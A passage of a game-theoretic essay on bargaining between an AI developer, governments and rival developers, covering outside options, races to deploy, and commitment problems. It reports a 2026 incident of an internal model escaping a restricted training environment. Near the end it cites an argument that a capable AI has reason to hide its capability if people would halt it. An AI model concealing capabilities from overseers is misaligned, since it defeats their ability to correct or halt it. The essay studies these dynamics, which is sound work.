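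Suppose instead that the AI already runs for the developer while the sides talk. For as long as the talks last, the developer receives benefits worth 90 units and the others receive 8. The developer can get its 90 without leaving, so it loses only its share of the surplus during a delay. The disagreement point is then (90, 8), and with equal patience the split is 91 and 9. If the developer's discount rate is 5% and the others' is 10%, the developer gets two thirds of the surplus, or 91.3 in total.

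Binmore and colleagues give the same advice for wage talks during a strike, where the disagreement payoffs should be what the firm and workers receive while the strike lasts. A better job elsewhere is an exit option for a worker, although economists often use it as the disagreement payoff.

In one of the two models that Binmore and colleagues compared in 1986, a chance event may end the talks after any refusal, even if both sides want to continue. An AI negotiation might end this way if hardliners took over a government or an accident made talks impossible. What each side would have after such a breakdown does belong in Nash's formula, because every refusal risks that outcome. If the sides don't mind waiting and fear only a breakdown that would leave them at (90, 8), the split is again 91 and 9.

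Real talks usually involve both impatience and a risk of breakdown. If talks break down at a rate of λ per year, and a breakdown would leave a side with *b* units, that side's disagreement payoff is

λ*b* / (λ + *r*),

where *r* is its discount rate. Suppose the AI is idle during the talks, the developer can't choose to leave, and a breakdown would lead to lone deployment. With discount rates of 5% and a breakdown rate of 5% a year, the disagreement point is (45, 4) and the developer gets 70.5 units. At a breakdown rate of 45% a year, it gets 86.9. If the developer could also leave whenever it liked, it would get 90 in both cases. The risk of breakdown would bring it more than its exit only at a rate above 200% a year, which means that the talks would last less than six months on average.

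A higher risk of breakdown also makes differences in patience less important, because both sides face the same risk. With discount rates of 5% and 10%, the developer's bargaining weight is 0.67 if breakdown is impossible, but only 0.52 if the breakdown rate is 45% a year.

This approach treats the risk of breakdown as fixed, but parties may raise it by pushing harder. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) models each side as choosing how tough to be. Being tougher brings a larger share but a higher chance that the talks fail and both get nothing. The side with the larger share has more to lose from failure, so it has less reason to push. Two identical sides therefore end up with equal shares. In one version of the model, both sides are so tough that the talks fail half the time, but under other assumptions failure is very rare.

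### Telling the cases apart in an AI negotiation

To set the disagreement point, the analyst should start with what the AI is doing during the talks and who benefits. If a chance event could end the talks, the payoffs after that event also count, with more weight the more likely the event is. The analyst then calculates the split, and only after that checks whether either side could do better by leaving.

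Suppose the developer uses the AI internally during the talks, which is worth 40 units to the developer and 20 to the others. The remaining 40 units require full deployment. The disagreement point is (40, 20), and an even split of the surplus gives the developer 60 units and the others 40. If the developer could get 55 units by fully deploying the AI alone, that option doesn't change the split. If it could get 90, the split changes to 90 for the developer and 10 for the others.

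The others may be able to change which case applies. Suppose they could keep the AI idle during the talks, much as the US government's order took Anthropic's newest models offline, instead of letting it run for the developer. They would go from 9 units to only 10 if the developer could still break off the talks and deploy alone, but to 50, an even split, if it couldn't. A pause is therefore worth much more to the others if they can still enforce it after the talks fail.

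It also matters whether lone deployment ends the talks. If the conflict causes a one-time loss of 2 units, nothing remains to bargain over after the developer deploys. But if the waste lasts as long as the conflict, because both sides keep guarding and sabotaging equipment, they could still agree to stop. The developer could then deploy first, bargain afterwards from (90, 8), and get 91 units. So if the developer can deploy and still negotiate afterwards, deployment belongs in the disagreement point even before it happens.

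### Who may leave, and when

The 90–10 split assumes that the developer can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer from the others, which gives the others a last chance to keep it in the talks. Shaked studied what happens if a party can instead leave right after the other side refuses its offer, as a trader might by hanging up the phone. The developer could then demand 92 units and say that the offer is final. The others would accept if they believed it, because refusing would leave them with 8. Shaked found some equilibria in which the other side believes such a threat and some in which it doesn't, so theory alone doesn't determine whether the developer gets 90, 92 or something in between.

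*On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* reaches a similar conclusion using a model of wage talks. A worker with a better offer elsewhere can leave whenever either side refuses a proposal. If both sides are patient enough, the wage can be anything from the outside offer to the entire net surplus. The worker sometimes leaves, which never happens in the simpler model. A developer in the worker's position might therefore deploy alone even though both sides would prefer an agreement.

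The developer may also have to wait before it can leave. Suppose an agreement would let both sides use the AI immediately, but the developer would need five years to replace its suppliers before it could deploy alone. If both sides have discount rates of 5%, the 90–10 split they would reach in five years is worth 70.1 units to the developer and 7.8 to the others today. Agreeing now avoids losing 22.1 units to delay, and equally patient sides split that gain equally. The developer gets about 81 units and the others 19. The others' advantage from the delay shrinks every year, so they should try to settle early.

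An exit option can even hurt the side that has it. *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Wickelgren, 2009) considers a seller who can end the talks and sell on the open market. A buyer who places a low value on the good might want to respond slowly, but the seller's ability to leave can limit such delays and leave the seller worse off. The simple calculation omits this effect because it treats both sides as knowing each other's payoffs.

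Theorists also don't fully agree on how outside options affect the outcome. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used a somewhat different model and reached very different conclusions, which worried Binmore and colleagues.

### What bargainers do in experiments

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the two ways of treating an exit. The conventional method, "split-the-difference", uses the exit as the disagreement payoff. Under the strategic method, "deal-me-out", the exit has no effect unless the bargainer would otherwise leave. If two people divide 100 units and only one can leave, with an exit worth 30, that person gets 65 under split-the-difference and 50 under deal-me-out. If the exit is worth 60, the predictions are 80 and 60. In the experiment, deal-me-out performed well compared with split-the-difference.

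Later evidence is mixed. Kahn and Munighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the discount factors, the outside options, the chance that bargaining would end and who moved first. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and the outcomes were often inefficient. Still, where the theory predicted larger differences in behaviour, the actual differences tended to be larger too. People without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. If the other parties did the same, they would ask for more than 10 units, and the developer, expecting this, might deploy alone.

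In *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2015) tested both rules on agreements that rest on honesty, between people who find it hard to resist breaking their word. They adapted each rule in two ways, and a version of deal-me-out clearly performed best.

The Aberdeen experiments by Anbarci and Feltovich fit neither rule perfectly. Deal-me-out predicts that disagreement payoffs below half of the total have no effect. People did respond to them, but less than the Nash solution predicts. When one person could get more than half alone, the combined response to the two people's payoffs should be 1 under either rule. Under the Nash solution, each person's payoff contributes half of that response, while under deal-me-out the stronger person's payoff contributes all of it. The close match with theory in those cases therefore doesn't show which rule is right. People also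 received their disagreement payoffs whenever they failed to agree, without having to walk out.

If a developer can get 90 units alone, the two rules give such similar shares that these experiments don't matter much. The experiments matter more when the developer could get around half of the total alone, because the wrong rule would then misstate its share by about 20 units.

### Groups that could leave together

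If the developer is bargaining with several parties, it might leave the talks with one of them and exclude the rest. Vohra and Ray treat such alternatives only as limits on the agreement. They treat an individual's exit option the same way if it differs from what the individual gets by doing nothing. They derive their treatment of groups from axioms close to Nash's and one new axiom, without assuming any particular order of offers.

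Suppose three parties are bargaining over 100 units and the AI is idle during the talks, so each party has nothing until they agree. An equal division gives each of them 33.3 units. Now suppose the developer can't deploy the AI alone but could do so with either of the other two, and the pair would have 80 units. If the pair could divide those 80 units in any way, the agreement would have to give the developer and each possible partner a combined total of at least 80. The most equal division of the 100 units that meets this condition is 60 for the developer and 20 for each of the others.

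However, Vohra and Ray argue that a breakaway group would have to divide its gains by the same rule. The pair would then split its 80 units evenly, and a developer that already had 40 would gain nothing by leaving. The solution gives the developer 40 units and each of the others 30. A threat to form a smaller alliance is therefore much weaker if its members would have to bargain with each other afterwards.

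The others may also fail to stay united. In an example from Vohra and Ray, three countries can cooperate to reduce pollution, and any reduction benefits all of them. If they are the same size, full cooperation gives each a payoff of about 3.46. But a country that leaves gets about 3.50, because the remaining two still find it worthwhile to cooperate. No division of the total can give all three that much, so one leaves and the result is inefficient. Governments that jointly withhold chips from a developer could face the same problem.

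## Adding a race between developers

Now suppose a rival is also building a powerful AI, and whoever finishes first takes control. The developer may then accept a smaller share to settle quickly. Its exit option is worth less if it has to wait to use it, because the rival may finish first. If the developer rushes to stay ahead, it may deploy an unsafe AI, and that risk makes deploying alone worth less than 90 units. In the running example, these effects range from less than 1 unit to more than 30, though people often treat them as a single "pressure to move fast".

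### What impatience costs the developer

Suppose at first that lone deployment is impossible and the AI stays idle during the talks. Both sides have discount rates of 5% a year, so without a race they would get 50 units each. The rival wins at a rate of 20% a year until the two sides reach an agreement, which ends the race. If the rival wins, the developer gets nothing.

The rival's victory is a breakdown of the talks, so the earlier formula for breakdowns, λ*b*/(λ + *r*), gives each side's disagreement payoff, with λ now the rate at which the rival wins. With equal discount rates, an even split of the surplus gives the developer

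50 + ½ × (*b*₁ − *b*₂) × λ/(λ + *r*),

where *b*₁ is what the rival's victory would leave the developer and *b*₂ is what it would leave the others. With the numbers above, this is 50 − 0.4*b*₂.

If the rival would leave the others 8 units, the developer gets 46.8. The race reduces its share by only about 3 units, because the others fear the rival almost as much as the developer does. But if the rival would give the others exactly what they could have got from the developer, the developer's share falls much further. If that share is *x*, then *b*₂ is 100 − *x*, and solving *x* = 50 − 0.4(100 − *x*) gives 16.7 units, which leaves 83.3 for the others.

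A common shortcut is to add the 20% to the developer's discount rate and leave the others' rate unchanged. The developer's share is then 5/(25 + 5), or 16.7% again. So the shortcut is correct only if the others don't care who wins.

The table gives the developer's share for different races.

| Rate at which the rival wins | Rival leaves the others 8 | Rival leaves the others 50 | Rival matches the developer's deal |
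|---|---|---|---|
| No race | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5% a year | 48 | 37.5 | 33.3 |
| 20% a year | 46.8 | 30 | 16.7 |
| 100% a year | 46.2 | 26.2 | 4.5 |

In the first column, the developer loses at most 4 units, even in an extremely fast race. In the last column, it loses almost everything if the race is fast. The middle column would apply if the winner still needed the others' consent and had to bargain with them on equal terms.

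A company that bargains with its own government may be near the last column if its rival is another domestic company, because the government could do about as well with either. The Pentagon's move from Anthropic to other suppliers suggests that switching can be quick. If the rival is a hostile state, the company is nearer the first column, because the government would also lose badly if that state won. This gives companies a reason to describe the race as one between countries, even when it isn't.

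A race can even help the developer. If the rival's victory would leave the developer with 20 units and the others with 8, the developer's share rises to 54.8, because the others now have more to fear from delay.

All of these figures depend on the agreement ending the race. A government could perhaps license one company and stop another, but it can't stop a foreign state in the same way, and an agreement that leaves the rival free to continue protects nobody. A race may also change the parties' bargaining power without ending the talks. *Embedded Nash Bargaining* (Lippman and McCardle, 2012) considers parties who negotiate over an asset that loses value with delay, while chance events change their relative shares of it. A rival's breakthrough could be such an event if it cut the developer's lead without deciding the race.

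### When the developer can deploy alone

If lone deployment is ready now and worth 90 units, the race doesn't reduce the developer's share. The developer could deploy alone today, before the rival can win, so the others still have to offer it 90.

The result changes if the developer needs another year of work before it can deploy alone. Suppose the others would get 8 units if the rival won. If both sides waited, they would reach the 90–10 split in a year unless the rival won first. After discounting and allowing for that risk, waiting is worth 70.1 units to the developer today and 9.2 to the others. Agreeing now adds 20.7 units, which they split evenly, so the developer gets 80.4. In the earlier example without a race, the developer's share fell to about 81 only when it was five years from deployment. With the race, a developer five years away would get only 59.2.

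If the AI already serves the developer during the talks, and the rival can't take that away, impatience affects only how the surplus of 2 units is divided. A developer that fears losing the chance of a deal, while the others do not, might have a bargaining weight of one sixth, and would then get 90.3 units instead of 91. Even a completely impatient developer would lose only its 1 unit of the surplus.

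But the rival might still be able to displace an AI that is already running. A benefit worth 90 units if it lasted forever is worth only 18 if the developer expects to lose it at a rate of 20% a year, since 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20) is one fifth. If the others would keep 8 units whoever won, the disagreement point is (18, 8), and an agreement that stopped the rival would give the developer 55 units. So an analyst should ask whether deployment wins the race or only gives the developer a temporary lead. In this example, the answer changes the developer's payoff by about 36 units, while the developer's impatience changes it by less than 1.

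### How rushing reduces the value of lone deployment

Suppose the developer has to rush if it deploys alone, and that rushing brings a 30% chance of a disaster in which everyone loses everything. Its expected payoff falls from 90 units to 63, and the others' falls from 8 to 5.6. If an agreement removes the danger, the surplus grows from 2 units to 31.4. Splitting that surplus evenly gives the developer 78.7 units in total and the others 21.3.

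The others gain in the bargain because the developer has much more to lose from a disaster. As with any risk of failure, they gain only as far as an agreement removes the danger. The next table shows how the parties would divide the 100 units if no disaster occurs, for different levels of danger under an agreement.

| Chance of disaster under an agreement | Developer gets | Others get |
|---|---|---|
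| 0% | 78.7 | 21.3 |
| 10% | 81.9 | 18.1 |
| 20% | 85.9 | 14.1 |
| 30% | 91 | 9 |

If lone deployment is an exit option, the developer loses more by rushing. With a safe agreement, it gets only 63 units and the others get 37. In a race where the rival would leave the others 8 units, the developer could get 46.8 by staying. Once the chance of disaster passes about 48%, exiting is worth less than that, so the exit option no longer affects the split.

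A developer might also choose not to rush. Suppose a year of work before lone deployment would remove the whole danger. If the rival wins at a rate of 20% a year, waiting is worth 70.1 units today, compared with 63 for rushing. The developer would rush only if the work took longer than about 17 months, or about four months if the rival's rate were 100% a year. An analyst therefore can't assume a 30% danger just because there is a race.

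*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calculates how much of the pressure to race during rapid AI progress comes from discounting, from the danger each developer creates for others, and from the contest itself. Here, the developer would own nearly everything if it succeeded, so it would bear 27 of the 29.4 units that people can expect to lose from a 30% chance of disaster. Ignoring the harm to others would hardly change its decision, so most of the reason to rush would have to come from the contest. These units don't count lives, though, and a developer that ignored deaths would be ignoring most of the harm.

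### Models of why developers would take the risk

*Racing to the precipice*, a technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), gives an early model of this problem. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works and 0 after a disaster. Here *e* measures enmity, ranging from 0, where a team doesn't care whose AI works, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

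Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all choose the same safety level, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it might have won anyway, and in that case it now runs a greater risk, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

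*s* = μ/(*en*),

or the team takes full precautions if this is above 1. Two teams with full enmity and μ = 1.4 choose a safety level of 0.7, which produces the 30% danger in the running example. The table applies other values to the example, with μ still at 1.4 and an agreement that removes the danger by stopping every team.

| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster | Developer gets | Others get |
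|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 91 | 9 |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 30% | 78.7 | 21.3 |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 53% | 69.1 | 30.9 |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 72% | 61.5 | 38.5 |

Having more developers in the race gets the others a better agreement but leaves them much worse off if there isn't one. With five teams, they could expect only 2.2 units if one team deployed alone. They would be foolish to welcome more competitors unless they were very confident of a deal, and a deal that has to stop five teams is presumably harder to reach than one that has to stop two.

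The most surprising result in the 2013 model is that knowing more about capabilities can increase the danger. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1.4, the danger is 30% if neither team knows any capabilities, 53% if each knows only its own, and 54% if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak can take risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to the first case, because nobody knew how hard AI was. That is much less true of companies today, which can compare one another's released models on the same tests.

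More recent work reaches a different conclusion about the effect of information. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any time, from a full pause to racing as fast as possible. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold back. The conclusions probably differ because teams in the 2013 model choose their safety once, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that choose repeatedly can also use it to check that the other is still holding back.

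In the 2026 model, firms are more likely to hold back if they are more patient (have a lower discount rate), if safety progresses faster or if the level of danger is higher. When the firms are level with each other, both pause if their capabilities are only moderately ahead of safety, but race if they are far ahead of it. One reason may be that danger grows more slowly as capabilities get further ahead of safety, so a firm already in great danger adds little more by continuing. The firms may still race even when safety progresses at close to their own top speed.

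Even great danger may not deter developers if they share it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from the standard result that investors should delay an irreversible project when a mistake would be costly. That result assumes an investor can lose only what it put in. In a race to general AI, a rival's mistake could destroy everyone, and the paper finds that developers may deploy early however large the catastrophe would be. Deploying early makes sense if each believes the other will deploy anyway, because waiting would give up its chance of winning without protecting it from the disaster.

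In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think states can escape this logic. They examine the argument that the United States must build superintelligence before China because the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they argue, racing is also extremely dangerous. A rival that expects to lose might attack first. Losing control of an AI able to defeat any army would be catastrophic, and rapid progress would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI might no longer answer to anyone at home.

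The first two dangers reduce the value of lone deployment for everyone. Adding a 10% chance of a war that destroys everything to the 30% chance of a disaster changes the disagreement point to (56.7, 5.04), and an even split of the surplus then gives the developer 75.8 units. The effect of concentration of power depends on who the developer is. If it is a democratic state, its citizens may lose the 90 units to whoever controls the AI, whereas a developer that is a small group controlling the AI itself loses nothing from this danger.

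Secrecy wouldn't solve the problem for a state that races. If spies can steal its research, it loses its lead, and if they can't, its rivals have more reason to attack. The state could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, were misled about its progress, or thought they might win the race. The last condition requires a close race, which leaves no time for safety work.

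Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. The threshold is this low because they assume that joint restraint is ten times as good as a race. If joint restraint were worth 3 to each state instead of 10, the threshold would be one in two.

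They also give an example of how a state could decide to race anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its AI, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control (full enmity in the 2013 model), it will go ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they find falling behind a rival unacceptable.

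*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the fear of falling behind. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and the experiment compared the effects of the level of risk, participants' attitudes to risk and their position in the race. Falling behind drove unsafe choices. This fits the version of the 2013 model in which teams know only their own capabilities and the weak ones take the most risks. The participants were playing for themselves in an idealised game, so it's hard to say how a board or a government would behave. But if the result carries over, an analyst should worry about the trailing developer's safety at least as much as the leader's.

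### Evidence of time pressure in 2026

None of these models measures how fast real developers are moving. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), published in November by the evaluation organisation METR after an 11-week investigation, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and that METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers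 become more productive also has a reason to buy more computing power for their experiments.

Faster progress doesn't show that a developer is impatient, and it could raise or lower the developer's share. If rivals speed up as much as Anthropic, the rate at which a rival wins might double from 20% to 40% a year. The developer's share without an exit would then fall from 16.7 units to 10 if the others didn't care who won, but only from 46.8 to 46.4 if the rival would leave the others 8 units. If only the developer speeds up, a five-year wait for lone deployment would shrink to two and a half years, and the developer's share would rise from 59.2 units to 69.9. METR studied only one company, so its estimate can't show which of these is happening.

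The redactions are more direct evidence of rivalry. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". But most companies protect trade secrets, including many that aren't racing their competitors.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision that critics cited in a November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, according to The Next Web. A race would explain the decision, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. But a company may also drop a commitment because it thinks its safeguards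 make a pause unnecessary. Anthropic argued this in August about its most capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The decision shows that Anthropic wanted to be free to continue, but not how much it would concede to the other parties to be able to continue.

Anthropic's later behaviour also doesn't fit simple impatience. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company delayed a model's release by six weeks, limited employees' use of it and said the delay could last longer. Anthropic will also try waiting two weeks before using frontier models to train new ones. Amodei wants legislation that would slow the whole industry, which would let Anthropic go more slowly without losing its place.

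OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks in August, and wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its largest planned training run remained on hold. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it explained in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links that pause to an internal research model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September.

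These pauses show that developers will still accept some delay despite the race, but they are too short to show much patience. If a rival wins at a rate of 20% a year and the developer's discount rate is 5%, an 11-day pause reduces the expected value of what the developer hopes to win by less than 1%, and a six-week pause reduces it by about 3%. Even a developer that expected a rival to win at a rate of 100% a year would lose only about 3% by pausing for 11 days, and it would accept that loss to avoid a larger risk of disaster.

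A developer may also have competitive reasons to pause. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would leave if the company didn't pause. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies less than two weeks before the September incident. A company that wants its rivals to stop too probably sees stopping alone as a disadvantage.

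A developer giving something up to end a delay would be better evidence of impatience. The closest case in 2026 may be Anthropic's promise, made while the government's order kept its newest models offline, to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. But Anthropic was also losing customers and revenue every day, so we can't tell from this concession how much of the pressure came from the race.

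## Checking that a deal can be struck in time and kept

The calculations so far are based on the assumptions that everyone knows which party can deploy the AI alone and that the parties will keep any agreement they make. Two powers in a race may not know which of them will become the developer. They have a reason to make a deal before they find out, but the deal is useful only if the winner keeps it, and the winner may be strong enough to ignore it.

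### What a deal is worth before anyone has won

In Forethought's example, the United States and China each control 10 units today. The winner of the race ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1, and each country's payoff is logarithmic in the units it controls.

A power's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed number of units it would value as much as its chances in the race. With logarithms to base 10, winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0. A power with a chance *p* of winning therefore expects 4*p*, and its certainty equivalent is 10^(4*p*). At even odds that is 100 units. If one power has a 90% chance, its certainty equivalent is 3,981 units and its rival's is 2.5. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after both powers receive their certainty equivalents.

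| Stronger power's chance of winning | Its certainty equivalent | Weaker power's certainty equivalent | Surplus | Stronger power's share, Nash | Stronger power's share, Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 (98%) | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 (60%) | 88.5% | 84.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 (9%) | 98.5% | 98.0% |

Forethought calculated the surplus but not how the powers would divide it. The last two columns apply the two bargaining solutions to their logarithmic payoffs. If the stronger power gets *x* units, the Nash solution maximises

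(log *x* − 4*p*) × (log(10,000 − *x*) − 4(1 − *p*)).

At odds of 90%, the Nash solution gives the stronger power 8,847 units and the weaker one 1,153. Splitting the surplus evenly in units would give the stronger power only 6,989. The weaker power does worse under the Nash solution because it is easier to satisfy, as the others were when they had square-root payoffs. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each power gets 82% of its largest possible gain, so the weaker one gets about 1,511 units.

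With linear payoffs, neither power would sign at even odds, and changing the odds doesn't make a deal possible. If the stronger power has a 90% chance of winning, the race is worth 9,000.1 units to it and 1,000.9 to the weaker one. These add up to 10,001, one unit more than the deal would divide, and the total is the same at any other odds.

Uncertainty about who will win doesn't increase the surplus in the running example either. If a coin toss decided which side became the developer, each side would expect 49 units, and the surplus would still be the 2 units that conflict wastes. But with logarithmic payoffs, the coin toss would be worth only 26.8 units to each side, and the surplus would rise to 46.3 units.

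The case for an early deal depends on how much the powers dislike risk. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that the United States and China would each prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of everything. That seems right for a government that mainly wants its country to survive and prosper, but less so for leaders who want to shape as much of the future as they can. If payoffs rise with the square root of resources, the surplus from a deal is 49% of the total when the odds are even, but only 18% when one side has a 90% chance of winning.

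Risk aversion also means the powers can still reach a deal when they disagree about the odds. If each thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, each will accept no less than 3,981 units, and the total of 10,000 is enough for both. If they are equally confident, a deal becomes impossible only when each puts its own chance above about 92.5%. With linear payoffs, even slight overconfidence on both sides would rule out a deal.

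Rivals may be overconfident about their own AI capabilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise, so rivals will probably reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains why they can't settle the disagreement just by sharing what they know. Each has secrets about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate that strength to get better terms or to hide it to keep a military advantage.

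### Why the weaker power wants to settle early

As the race goes on, the odds become clearer. Forethought assumes that both powers have the same information and use it rationally, so neither can expect the odds to move in a particular direction. If the stronger power has an 80% chance of winning today, it might be equally likely to have a 70% or a 90% chance next year, which still averages 80%.

The expected surplus, by contrast, can only shrink as the powers learn more. At 80% the surplus is 8,409 units. Next year it would be either 9,353 or 6,016, which averages 7,685. The average falls because a step towards certainty reduces the surplus by more than an equal step towards even odds increases it. Forethought proves that this holds from any starting point.

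Forethought concludes that the weaker power should want to settle early, while the stronger one has a reason to hold out. If they split the surplus evenly in units, the stronger power gets 5,789 units by settling today. If they settled next year instead, it would get either 5,308 or 6,989, an average of 6,148. The weaker power gets 4,211 today but could expect only 3,852 next year.

According to Forethought, the weaker power can use the surplus that delay would destroy to persuade the stronger one to settle now. Delay hurts both powers because neither knows which way the odds will move, and both dislike the risk. It doesn't destroy any units, since a deal next year would still divide all 10,000, and on average the stronger power gains exactly the 359 units that the weaker one loses. But because of the risk, waiting is worth only about 6,091 guaranteed units to the stronger power and 3,759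 to the weaker one, or 9,849 in total. The stronger power therefore needs about 301 more units to settle today, and the weaker one would give up to 452.

Whether the stronger power needs compensation to settle now depends on how the two would divide the units. Under the Nash solution, both want to settle now. The stronger power gets 7,847 units today and values waiting at about 7,804, while the weaker power gets 2,153 today and values waiting at 1,895. The stronger power already gets most of the units, so better odds would add less to its share than they would under an even split of the surplus.

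Leaders who make a deal early may sign away resources whose value they don't yet understand, a risk these figures don't include. Forethought suggests capping how much the parties can commit, or adding a clause that voids the deal if a future AI that both trust finds it badly conceived. That clause would protect a party that made a mistake, but it would also give the eventual winner a respectable excuse to abandon the deal.

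### Why the winner may not keep its promise

An even split agreed at even odds needs no enforcement at first, since both powers prefer 5,000 guaranteed units to the race. Once one power's chance of winning passes about 92.5%, that power prefers the race, and the deal needs enforcement. A power that is certain to win can double its holding by breaking the deal.

This is a commitment problem. Both parties prefer a deal to conflict, but they fail to reach or keep one because they can't trust each other to honour it later. Fearon shows that this can cause war even between states that know everything about each other and agree on who would win. A declining state may attack because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. Before 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared Russia's growing power. Russia might have wanted to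 promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone could see that Austria would have no way to hold a stronger Russia to that promise.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that bargaining breaks down if one side's power grows by more in a single period than the surplus from avoiding a fight. Suppose two states share 100 units a year, and a war would permanently destroy 10% of this flow and give the winner the rest. If each has an even chance of winning, each can expect 45 units a year from fighting now. If the rising state's chance increases to 80% next year, it will be able to demand 72 units a year, leaving the other with 28.

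The declining state would rather fight now, for an expected payoff of 45. The rising state could offer it all 100 units this year, but that would prevent war only if the declining state valued a unit next year at less than about 76% of a unit today. If both states are very patient, war follows whenever the rising state's chance of winning increases by more than about 11 percentage points in one period. If war destroyed only 2% of the flow, an increase of just over 2 points would be enough. Promises are therefore especially fragile when conflict is decisive and destroys little, as with lone deployment in the running example.

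Mohseni applies the same reasoning to parties that can stop an AI's development but can't control the finished system. Suppose an unfinished AI controls 40 units and the developer still needs the others, so each side has 20. The finished AI would control 100 units, but the developer could then deploy it alone, and an even split of the surplus would leave the others with 9. The others will halt development if they still can, because 20 is more than 9. Both sides would do better if the AI were finished and each got more than 20 of the 100 units.

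In Mohseni's model, the weaker side halts development whenever the later agreement would give it less than it has now. The case for halting is stronger if the AI will be more independent, if it will have more bargaining power, or if the weaker side would lose more from conflict. If the stronger side could bind itself in advance to giving the weaker side a certain share later, the weaker side would never halt development when both could gain from continuing.

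A binding promise would also change the terms. While the others can still halt the project, the disagreement point is (20, 20), and an even split of the surplus gives each side 50 units. After the AI is finished, the others can expect only 9 units. They should therefore insist on a binding promise before they give up the power to halt. Mohseni similarly argues that the parties have to bargain over the terms of any commitment device, so one built later will reflect the stronger side's greater power.

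The developer might instead try to finish before the others notice. Mohseni shows that if people would halt a highly capable AI, even a well-aligned one has a reason to hide its capability. A developer could reason the same way. Without a binding promise, the developer would get 91 units by finishing and 20 if the others halted it. If the others had a 50% chance of detecting the concealment, the developer would gain by hiding its progress as long as doing so used up less than 35.5 units.

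If the others could see everything the developer did, they might prevent the problem altogether. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes an argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that military build-ups take time to produce results, so a powerful state that detects one early can deter its rival from starting by threatening to strike before it is complete. The threat works only if the state detects the build-up in time, which is much harder with a training run than with a nuclear plant.

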